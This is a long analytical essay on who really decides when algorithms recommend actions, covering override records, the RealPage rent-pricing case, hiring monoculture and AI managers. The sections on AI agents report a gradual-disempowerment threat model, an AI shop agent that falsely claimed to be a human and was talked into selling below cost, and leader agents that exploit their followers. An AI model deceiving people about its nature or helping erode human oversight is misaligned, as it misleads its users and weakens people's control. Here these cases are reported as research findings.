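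Grocery managers overrule demand forecasts to avoid empty shelves, according to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*. If a manager gets the blame for empty shelves but not for rotten lettuce, she will order too much however good her information is. A chain that also held her responsible for waste might get better decisions without restricting her overrides.

### Twenty outcomes out of a thousand

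Many firms already keep override records, which can serve as a rough measure of who decides. Suppose a dispatcher receives 1,000 recommendations in a month and overrides 50, and headquarters later reverses 30 of those overrides. Her choice replaced the system's in the remaining 20 cases, so she visibly determined 2% of the outcomes.

Headquarters decided the 30 outcomes it reversed. It is harder to tell who controlled the outcome of the 950 recommendations she approved, because the records look the same whether she checked each one or pressed "accept" without looking. If she checked them, she had real authority over them all, and the 2% mainly reflects a good system; otherwise she had almost none.

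A researcher could tell these cases apart by planting recommendations that the dispatcher has enough information to recognise as wrong, such as an order assigned to a courier whose van is in the garage, and intercepting them before they cause harm. The table compares two invented dispatchers who both override 5% of ordinary recommendations.

| | Dispatcher who checks | Dispatcher who defers |
|---|---|---|
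| Overrides among 900 ordinary recommendations | 45 (5%) | 45 (5%) |
| Overrides among 100 planted errors | 80 (80%) | 5 (5%) |
| Planted errors still corrected if headquarters reverses 60% of overrides | 32 | 2 |

The gap between the two override rates is 75 points for the dispatcher who checks and zero for the one who defers. The catch rate alone would be misleading, since someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. In the car-parts study, the gap was about 3 points. Those managers changed many outcomes, so they had authority, but they used it with little regard to whether the model was right.

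The careful dispatcher catches 80 errors but prevents only 32 of them if headquarters reverses good and bad overrides at the same rate. Researchers should check whether headquarters reverses overrides less often when the dispatcher is clearly right.

The planted errors have to be rare. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, notes that people may rely on a tool differently once its false alarms increase. A dispatcher who saw an obvious mistake in one of every ten assignments would probably start checking all of them. A rate of one in a hundred would affect her behavior less, but the researcher would need ten times as many recommendations to get the same number of tests.

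Real errors can also show whether people simply defer to a system. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes research on a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where incorrect input sometimes produced the wrong risk score. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it. Their ordinary override rate could not have shown this.

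It also helps to record what people would have chosen without advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on an image-sorting job, recorded each worker's own choice before showing the AI's recommendation. This separated workers who already agreed with the AI from those who deferred by switching to its answer.

Deferring can be sensible. The AI in that experiment was right 85% of the time, so a worker who was right 70% of the time on her own would do better by always following it. Workers knew that the researchers were tracking how often they adopted its recommendations. Some may have kept their own answers to look competent, in which case the experiment understates how often workers would defer in private.

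### Relying too much on recommendations

Asking people to choose before they see the advice may also change how hard they think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to reduce over-reliance, meaning following an AI when it is wrong. Three "cognitive forcing" designs were meant to make people think about a decision, as a checklist or a compulsory pause can in medicine. The experiment, with 199 online participants, compared these with two simpler designs that explained the AI's advice and with no AI at all.

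The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but the researchers had expected people to find the stricter ones complex and less usable. A dispatcher with 18 seconds per assignment also has no time for a compulsory pause, so a firm that wanted her to think would have to send her fewer assignments.

Involving people can also make decisions worse. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they handed over the decision completely. That share rose by 7 percentage points when participants kept a role in the decision, but their involvement made the decisions less accurate. A firm might still let its staff override the system to get them to accept it, and tolerate a few bad overrides.

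Over-reliance and needless overrides can occur together. Summarising earlier research, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that people often underuse algorithmic recommendations and at other times fail to correct the algorithm's mistakes. The car-parts managers did both, so making them more sceptical of the model would have reduced over-reliance but increased needless overrides.

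Online experiments may also exaggerate how much experienced staff defer. *Discretion in the Loop* argues that experiments with people hired online often miss the knowledge of real decision-makers and the complexity of the institutions they work in. An online participant has little besides her own guess to weigh against a recommendation, while the hotline staff could draw on their experience. In the stocking experiments, unnecessary overrides were the larger problem.

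### Changing the system itself

Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested whether workers could have a say in a system's settings rather than only in individual decisions. She ran a laboratory experiment for the OECD with workers in three German manufacturing firms. She altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the system's design.

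With such a simulation, a group could, for example, slow the pace of a task or give workers more choice over its order, and then consider how output would change, without risking a real production line.

The three sides agreed on a design that they thought would improve jobs and keep the productivity gains. Aloisi and De Stefano present this as a finding that consultation preserved those gains, but Milanez claims only that stakeholders "deem" the design to do so. Their judgement is some evidence, since managers had good reason to object if they expected output to fall, and workers know which steps slow them down. But people who have just negotiated a compromise may be too confident that it will work. A firm could check by using the original design and the agreed one in alternate weeks and comparing output, mistakes and sick leave.

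Milanez calls for further research with more participants and in other sectors and countries. Outside Germany, workers may not have a works council whose agreement the employer needs.

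## When many organisations use the same system

A works council can bargain with an employer over how the employer uses its software. If a supplier rents the same software to the employer's competitors, the supplier controls some of the most important settings, and the council never meets the supplier. Each customer keeps its formal authority, but the supplier can influence decisions at all of them.

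The best-documented case concerns American apartment rents. RealPage, a company in Texas, licenses software that recommends rents to landlords every day. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, accusing it of helping landlords coordinate their rents, and in January 2025 they added six property management companies to the case. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) includes the full complaint. The Justice Department and RealPage settled before trial, so the following account of how the software worked is allegation, though much of it cites RealPage's own documents and landlords' statements.

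### How RealPage recommended a rent

Landlords who used RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, shared records that RealPage updated every night. The records showed what each tenant paid after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and how many people had visited a building or applied to live there. RealPage also collected data through its other products and made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask about rents and occupancy. The two programs covered about 3 million apartments, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million. Landlords who set their rents by hand could therefore be supplying data that the software used to price nearby buildings.

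Hayek thought that this kind of knowledge could not reach a central office. A landlord can see the rent a competitor advertises, but not the discount the competitor gave to fill an apartment or the rent he offered a tenant for renewing.

AI Revenue Management used the data in several steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its models on millions of leases. The resulting estimates of supply and demand applied to customers across the country.
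2. Every night, the program compared a building with similar properties nearby, and checked whether it was filling its apartments as fast as forecast.
3. It estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, and recommended a price for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments.
4. Once the property manager had entered a price for the floor plan, the program adjusted it for each apartment, for example because of a good view or because too many leases would end at the same time.

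Some of the rules favoured higher rents. The program never recommended less than the lowest rent it had calculated for comparable apartments, but it could recommend more than the highest. It raised the price of a lease that would end when many others did, but did not lower the price of one that would end when few did.

The last step could use competitors' data even if the manager had rejected the recommended price, because an override changed only the starting price and the same rule still turned that price into a rent. The Justice Department therefore argued that a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents that reflected private information about his competitors.

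### The effort of saying no

A manager could accept all the morning's recommendations at once. To decline, she had to handle each floor plan separately and give a business reason that the model could not have taken into account, such as building work nearby. At most landlords, a RealPage adviser then read her reason. The landlord had the right to decide, and the manager normally exercised it, but if the adviser disagreed with her, he took the matter to her regional manager.

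Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations within limits. RealPage's default limits were changes of 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn this feature on with a limit of 0%. The software accepted no changes at that setting, but the adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limit.

From January 2017 to June 2023, managers set prices within 1% of RealPage's recommendation in 40–50% of cases, and within 5% in more than 85%. The second figure is weak evidence of influence, though the Justice Department cites it as such, because a manager can ignore a recommendation and still be within 5% of it. For example, if yesterday's rent was $1,500 and the program recommends $1,530, a manager who keeps the old rent is within 2% of the recommendation. The extra work and scrutiny that came with declining a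 recommendation are better evidence that RealPage had some real authority over rents.

### Coordination or better pricing?

Landlords coordinate when they set rents to maximise their joint profit. Suppose a landlord with 100 tenants considers raising the rent by $30 a month. Five tenants would leave, each of whom brings in $700 a month after costs. The other 95 would pay $2,850 more in total, but the landlord would lose $3,500 from the departures, so the increase would reduce his monthly profit by $650. Suppose, however, that two of the five would move to buildings whose owners use the same software, and would bring in $700 a month each there. The landlords who use the software would together lose only $2,100 from the departures, so the increase would raise their joint monthly profit by $750.

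The increase still costs the first landlord $650, so he has a reason to reject it. It therefore matters how hard the software made it to decline.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested whether competition or joint profit maximisation among users of the same pricing software better explained American rents. They used data from 2005 to 2019 on which management companies adopted pricing software, and on rents and occupancy in individual buildings. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better, and they estimate that it raised the markup, the gap between rent and cost, by an average of $25 a month on each of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

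In slides presented the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimated the increase at $53, which would be about $2.7 billion a year. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. They also found that adopters charged more and had emptier buildings as the software spread, but found no sign of coordination between users of *different* software. They wrote that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

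The White House Council of Economic Advisers tried to isolate the cost of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated the cost at $70 a month per apartment in buildings that used the software, and more than $3.8 billion in total for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The calculation used Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of how renters respond to prices, according to the council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), so it does not independently confirm their findings.

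The main rival explanation is that the software responds better to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim also found evidence for this, since landlords with the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. The lower rents are awkward for the Justice Department, which quotes RealPage's claim that its software curbs landlords' instinct to cut prices sharply in a weak market. But responding better to demand does not alone explain why the signs of coordination appeared only among users of the same program.

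Shared information might explain it. A landlord who learns that his competitors are nearly full may raise his rent purely for his own benefit, and users of the same program would tend to learn the same things. Each landlord would then still make his own decision, but with information his competitors would normally keep from him.

An article on PYMNTS, a business news site, uses work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to argue that landlords gain little from coordinating when their buildings are full. In the example above, the rent increase is profitable only if two tenants can move to other buildings in the group, which they cannot do if those buildings are full. This could explain why the estimated effect is small, but it does not show that the effect is zero.

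### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how the settlement with RealPage restricts both the data and the features that discouraged landlords from deciding for themselves.

| | Before, according to the Justice Department | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' private data in daily recommendations | Used in nearly every step | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
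| Leases used to train the models | Could be recent | At least 12 months old and no longer active |
| Geographic detail in the models | Not limited | No finer than a state, or the whole country for new models |
| Lowest and highest prices | Firm minimum, flexible maximum | Equal flexibility in both directions, with limits set by the landlord |
| Automatic acceptance | Default limits, which RealPage pressed landlords to widen | Each landlord sets the limits |
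| Declining a recommendation | Written reasons and possible escalation | RealPage may not obstruct it, or reward landlords for accepting |

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for at least three years. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Nelson's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*.

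The settlement gives landlords more control over whether to accept a price, but RealPage still designs the model that produces it. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, argues that a common pricing rule can raise rents without any shared data. If RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, each could safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that the others had probably received the same advice. Rents would then rise together even though every landlord had rejected the recommendation.

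The institute also objects that landlords may still enter information they have gathered about competitors. In a city with a few large landlords who regularly exchange such information, this could restore much of what the settlement removed. The Justice Department considered eight comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

A proposed settlement with Pinnacle, one of the property managers, partly addresses the problem of common rules. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says that Pinnacle may not agree with a competitor to use a particular pricing product. But if ten landlords independently choose the market-leading product, they end up with the same pricing rule without making such an agreement.

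Renters also sued, and in October 2026 a court gave final approval to $359.9 million in settlements with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, according to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The renters' claims against RealPage continue. Beck (2026), in *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*, reports that the judge refused to let state attorneys general join talks on a possible further settlement but will consider their objections to its terms.

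### Rejected by every employer

Shared software can also affect people when nobody is trying to coordinate. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) examines what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In hiring, for example, this could matter even if the algorithm is no worse than the methods it replaces.

Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so about three people are rejected everywhere. If all five use the same system, they all reject the same 2,000 people.

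| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, if mistakes are independent | Applicants, if all use the same system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| One | 4,096 | 0 |
| Two | 2,048 | 0 |
| Three | 512 | 0 |
| Four | 64 | 0 |
| All five | 3 | 2,000 |

The employers make 10,000 wrong rejections in total whether or not they use the same system, and no employer would notice a difference in its own results. With the same system, many more people get through at all five employers. But most people need only one job, so the 2,000 rejected everywhere lose far more than the others gain.

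A more accurate system would not necessarily solve this. If the shared system wrongly rejected only 5% of suitable applicants, each employer would make a quarter as many mistakes. But 500 people would still be rejected by every employer, compared with 3 when the employers made their mistakes independently.

The figure of 3 is a best case, because employers make similar mistakes even when they don't share software. Some applicants have unusual careers that most recruiters misjudge. If half the applicants each had a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected by each employer and the other half had none, the average would still be 20%, but about 51 people would be rejected by all five. The figure of 2,000 is a worst case, since employers can use the same scores differently. If their cut-offs excluded 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of suitable applicants, only the lowest-scoring 10%, or 1,000 people, would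 be rejected by all five, because the least demanding employer would not exclude the others.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) asks whether monoculture leads to "outcome homogenization", which in hiring would mean that the same applicants are rejected everywhere. Researchers could measure this by sending the same applications to several employers' systems and dividing the number of people rejected by every system by the number expected by chance. In the example, that ratio is 2,000 to 3.2, or 625. The test would also be useful where employers buy from different suppliers, because their hiring tools may run on the same language model. The tools might then make many of the same mistakes, while the employers would think they were getting separate opinions.

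*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical study of hiring, is more reassuring. The price of anarchy measures how much total welfare a market loses because everyone acts in their own interest. The study calculates a limit on this loss when employers act on advice, and concludes that in markets like the one it models, monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It does not settle how much harm monoculture does in other models.

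A small loss in total welfare can fall heavily on a few people. If the employers fill their vacancies with other suitable applicants, output may hardly change, but the same 2,000 people stay out of work. Competition might help them, because an employer with a different system could hire suitable people the others had overlooked. A sixth employer with an independent error rate of 20% would recognise about 1,600 of the 2,000 as suitable, but it would have to know that they were worth looking for.

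### Market share and control

Control can also become concentrated because a few firms grow large. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms. They cite research on rising concentration across industries, including some studies that link it to information technology. They consider the early evidence largely consistent with their predictions, but note that these analyses do not yet account for transformative AI.

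One reason for such a link is that a large firm can spread the cost of software over more sites. If a pricing system costs $10 million to build, a chain with 1,000 shops pays $10,000 per shop, while a chain with 10 pays $1 million. But causation could also run the other way, since firms that are already large have more reason to build such systems.

A supplier that rents out a similar system for $10,000 per shop removes the large chain's advantage. Small firms can then survive, and the market may become less concentrated. Goldfarb expects this, and points to the tools that marketplaces and Shopify offer small sellers. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage protects a similar benefit. If a landlord has too little rental history for the software to work, RealPage may use data from a building in a different metropolitan area, which the department allowed so that smaller or less established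 owners could still use the software. These owners can price their apartments without a pricing department or a large management company, but RealPage gains more customers whose prices it can influence.

Market share can be a poor indicator of who controls decisions. By its own estimate, RealPage had at least 80% of the market for commercial rent-setting software. But the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that landlords used its software for only about one in four apartments in multifamily buildings, and for at least 10% of all rental homes. If managers closely followed 45% of the recommendations for those apartments, rents closely matched RealPage's recommendations in only about 11% of all multifamily apartments.

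These figures could also understate RealPage's influence, because a recommendation can affect a rent without determining it, and landlords who don't use the software may raise their own rents when their competitors do. Use of the software also varied by city, which matters because renters have to choose among local landlords, however competitive the national market is. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

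A shared tool gives a small firm more independence if the firm can change the settings and stop using it. A shopkeeper who can take her sales records to another supplier next month has more control than a landlord whose only alternative is a program with much worse data. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's customers were in the landlord's position because no other supplier could match RealPage's access to private lease data.

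## AI agents that direct people and other agents

In all the cases described so far, somebody could still change the system. RealPage's staff designed its pricing rules, and a product manager at Amazon could switch off enforcement within minutes. Landlords and warehouse managers may have lost control of decisions, but other people gained it. Some researchers argue that AI could eventually leave nobody able to change the system.

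AI agents are the nearest existing example of systems that can do whole jobs. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, and may give instructions to people or to other systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, notes that most discussion concerns people who delegate to agents, but that agents can also delegate to other agents and to people. The paper treats ride-hailing and logistics software as an early form of AI delegating to people.

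### How people could lose control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
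2. People keep these institutions in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the institutions cannot function without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
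5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. A company can use its wealth to change regulation, for example, and then profit from the change.
6. If this happens in many institutions at once, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Strikes show how an institution's need for labour protects people. Some of the delivery platforms that Dasgupta and colleagues studied held talks with riders' representatives, because the platforms could not deliver meals without riders. If machines made the deliveries, riders could still protest, but refusing to work would not interrupt the service. Governments similarly need workers to pay taxes, and soldiers and police officers to follow orders. A government that taxed AI companies and enforced the law with machines would have less reason to listen to these groups.

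Competition puts pressure on firms to adopt AI agents. Suppose two parcel firms each spend £4.80 on a delivery and charge £5. One cuts its cost to £4.30 by handing planning and dispatch to agents, then lowers its price to £4.70. The other would lose money at that price, so it has to adopt agents too or lose its customers, even if both owners would rather have kept their dispatchers.

This pressure exists only if agents working alone do better than agents working with people. The model by Athey and her co-authors suggests that a firm can sometimes gain by leaving the final decision to a person, in which case competition would reward firms that do so.

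### Can owners and voters keep control?

People can control an institution without working in it. Shareholders who have never visited a company's factories can replace its directors, and governments listen to pensioners because pensioners vote. On this view, people could live off what AI produces while still owning the companies and electing the governments.

But ownership would protect only those who own something. Most people live mainly on wages, and if AI replaced their work they would depend on the state to redistribute income. Owners could also lose real authority while keeping their formal rights, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior. An owner who cannot follow her company's plans can still see whether it makes a profit, and can replace its management or software if it doesn't. She would therefore keep more control over profit than over things that are harder to measure, such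 as whether the company treats customers honestly.

Kulveit and colleagues think elections could likewise continue while votes had less effect. For example, voters might elect a government that promised to tax AI companies more heavily, but it might struggle to do so if it relied on those companies' systems to draft the budget and predict the tax's effects. Pensioners can still vote after they stop working, but this is only partly reassuring, because the officials and soldiers who carry out an election's result are themselves people who work, pay taxes and expect a pension.

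Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Some governments funded mainly by oil need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that a state can keep serving people it no longer depends on for revenue, though even oil states need human officials and soldiers.

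Another objection is that institutions check one another, since a government can regulate companies and newspapers can expose a government. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could weaken all these checks at once, because each depends on human participation. This shows that the checks might fail together, but not that they will. If a law required both parcel firms to keep human dispatchers, neither would lose customers by doing so. Such a law would be harder to sustain for goods that foreign firms could produce more cheaply without people.

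*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress might be interrupted, because AI developers need investment, electricity and political permission, and mass unemployment could threaten all three while people still had the power to act. But a government in a crisis might rely on AI even more.

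The weakest part of the argument seems to be the claim that when institutions need people less, people also lose the controls they use deliberately. Nobody can test this directly while institutions still depend on human work. But researchers can already study whether managers who have the final say actually control the decision, whether workers resist an AI manager as they would a human one, and whether AI agents can run a business or restrain one another.

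### Choosing from a list that the system wrote

In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI that recommends actions. Park argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and describing their trade-offs, even if managers must still approve the decision.

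Suppose a retailer has to close one of its 40 shops, and an AI system proposes three candidates. The manager studies all three, rejects the system's top recommendation and closes another. The system's shortlist had already ruled out closing the other 37 shops, even though her override makes her look in charge. If she would have closed one of those 37 had she seen all the figures, she may never find out.

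To test for this kind of control, a colleague could draw up a second list without the system's help. If the manager often preferred a shop that appeared only on the colleague's list, the system had been influencing her decisions by what it left out. Override rates and planted errors in individual recommendations would not reveal this influence.

A system that suggests options can also give a manager more control. Park notes that AI can find possibilities that would otherwise take a lot of work to find. A manager who would have looked only at the two shops with the lowest sales might learn of a third whose lease is about to end. The system is more likely to help her if she can add shops to its list and ask why it left others out.

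According to Park, much of the authority that managers lose goes to the supplier of the AI. Suppliers train their language models to follow values such as honesty and avoiding harm. An organisation that rents a model can change its instructions, and employees can change their questions, but neither can undo the training.

Park measures how far a model's advice would have to move before it changed its recommendation. Suppose a model answers the same question many times and recommends option B with probability *p*, which is more than one half. The smallest shift that would bring the two options level is

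½ ln(0.5/*p*) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − *p*)).

This is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0.51 if the model recommends B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the supplier's training allows less movement than this distance, no instruction from the customer will make the model favour option A.

Park tested models, including Meta's Llama before and after this kind of training, on 20 decisions with two options each. The trained Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In other tasks, training also changed which groups a model favoured when the groups' interests conflicted.

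The comparison between the two versions of Llama is good evidence that training caused the rigidity. The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because Park could not test them before training. Rigidity can be useful, since few customers should want a model they can talk into hiding a safety defect. A manager can still choose option A against the model's advice, but if she seldom does, the supplier's staff have influenced her decision through their training choices, probably without thinking about her shops.

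### Working for an AI manager

Workers can also limit what a manager does by protesting, working less or leaving. If they react less strongly to an AI manager, an employer could gain power over them even while it still needs their labour.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in Britain for *Toward human-centered AI management* and found that 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, while 34.5% disapproved of AI assistants and 29.6% of AI co-workers. People who expected an AI manager to reduce their autonomy or leave them no way to appeal were less willing to accept one.

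The researchers then hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to take a personality test. They told the workers that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously and, if so, award them a $1.30 bonus. Of the workers assigned to the algorithm, 63.9% took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% of those assigned to the researcher. The two groups also did not differ significantly in motivation, in how fair they found the judgement, or in their willingness to do similar work again. The researchers deliberately gave some workers the wrong result. Workers who had taken the test seriously but were refused the bonus found this about equally unfair whether the algorithm or the researcher had refused it.

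The algorithm was a simple script that made one decision about a bonus, and the human manager used the same fixed criteria. The experiment shows how people responded to being told that an algorithm was judging them, but not how they would respond to one that set their targets or could dismiss them. The survey and the experiment also involved different people, so the results do not show that anyone's objections disappeared with experience.

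A later experiment gave the AI more control over pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues had 382 people make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager.

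| Manager | Workers rated "advanced" | Average pay per round | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled human player | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| A human player advised by the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| A rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| An AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, but workers did not find it less fair overall. Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves. This reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because people see less disrespect in a machine's judgement. Dong and colleagues warn that an employer could use this to cut pay without protest.

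This would be a quicker way for workers to lose influence than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, since the employer would not have to replace anyone. But the other AI system paid about 60% less than human managers, and motivation fell, so tolerance seems to have limits. The experiment lasted only about 40 minutes, and the workers could not talk to one another. In a real workplace, they might discover that almost nobody was getting the top rate and object together.

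Nobody seems to have intended to cut pay. The researchers fitted the rule-based AI to the distribution of ratings that people had given, yet it rated hardly anyone as advanced. They could have adjusted it, and an employer could do the same if its wage bill fell. An employer that noticed the fall and left the system unchanged would be choosing the lower pay.

The managers who received the AI's advice kept most of their authority. Average pay differed by 11 cents between the human level and the AI's. Under the advised managers, it moved only 3 cents from the human level towards the AI's, and that difference could have been due to chance.

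Field experiments with employees have produced mixed results. Qin, Jia and colleagues, in *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence*, found that employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager at structured, data-heavy evaluations. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, found that AI could raise productivity by improving the feedback employees received, but that telling them it came from AI could lower productivity. Employers might therefore want to hide AI's role in feedback, whereas the picking experiment at Alibaba gave them a reason to exaggerate AI's role.

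People may also object to AI managers for reasons that don't show up in a short task. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, review research in which people felt they had lower status under an algorithmic manager, including when a language model gave them live instructions. People also found the same supportive message less empathetic if they thought AI had written it. Li and Bitterly, in *AI Managers May Be Efficient—But Do Workers Trust Them?*, asked 400 American employees to imagine working as delivery drivers. These employees trusted an AI manager less than a human one, even when pay and monitoring were the same. Status and trust might matter little to someone working for a $1.30 bonus but a good deal to someone deciding whether to stay in a job for five years.

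### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. The agent, named Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was the owner of a vending machine, was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

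Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. People did the physical work. According to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025), the agent could ask staff by email to restock the machine. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the email tool could not send real emails and that Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing. Claudius could therefore reach the outside world only through the two companies, which could have refused an order or closed the shop at any time.

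The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the shop lost money because Claudius sold goods for less than they cost. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic says Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claudius had the right to set prices, but customers who were good at asking for discounts gained some of the real control over them.

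For a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but describes the results as mixed. How much the boss contributed to the improvement is unclear because the model changed too. A boss that runs on a similar model may also share its subordinate's weaknesses, so a company should not treat it as an independent check.

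Anthropic kept control throughout because it could replace the model, rearrange the hierarchy and end the trial. The shop's losses also gave it an obvious reason to step in. The owner of a steadily profitable agent would have less reason to examine its decisions, and might lose the ability to run the business without it. In a harder test, a profitable agent would hire staff and schedule their shifts, and researchers would record how often people changed its decisions and how much money or effort that took.

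### The work that agents lead at AI companies

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Claude did this work under human supervision.

The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also the company's own assessment. It added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

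The share of projects that agents lead doesn't measure how much control they have over decisions. Suppose agents lead 26 of a laboratory's 100 projects. People still have a great deal of control if they choose all 100 and regularly stop those that are going badly, but if they approve whatever projects the agents suggest, the agents may have real authority over more than 26. It would be more useful to know how often people changed an agent's plans and whether they caught the bad plans.

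Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can reliably oversee. Someone responsible for ten agents that each make 30 choices an hour has 12 seconds for each choice, less than the dispatcher with 200 assignments has. Other agents could do some of the checking, but agents tend to carry out any request that does not break an explicit rule. If each agent in a chain of three questions only 20% of mistaken instructions, about half (0.8³ = 51%) will pass through the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose designing agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

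### Agents that hand decisions to a leader

An agent might also misuse its authority over other agents. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, October 2026) studies whether the threat of losing followers can prevent this.

In one game, each of 30 agents can stay independent and pay a fee of 1 per round, or join a group whose members split a single fee equally. Each follower in a group hands its decisions to the leader, which costs it 0.6 per round. In a group of two, the follower's total cost would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than the fee for staying independent. In a group of three, each follower's cost falls to about 0.93, so joining is worthwhile if the leader is honest.

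The leader can exploit a follower by taking another 0.4 from it each round. Followers can leave only after every fifth round. An exploited follower is always worse off than an independent agent, because it loses a total of 1 from the exploitation and the loss of control before paying any of the fee.

When a follower leaves a group of *m* agents, the share of the fee that the leader pays rises by 1/(*m* − 1) − 1/*m*, which is much larger in small groups than in large ones. The figures below assume that an exploited follower always leaves and is never replaced, and they account for the 1% chance that the game ends after any round.

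| Size of the group, including the leader | Leader's gain from exploiting one follower for five rounds | Leader's later loss when that follower leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
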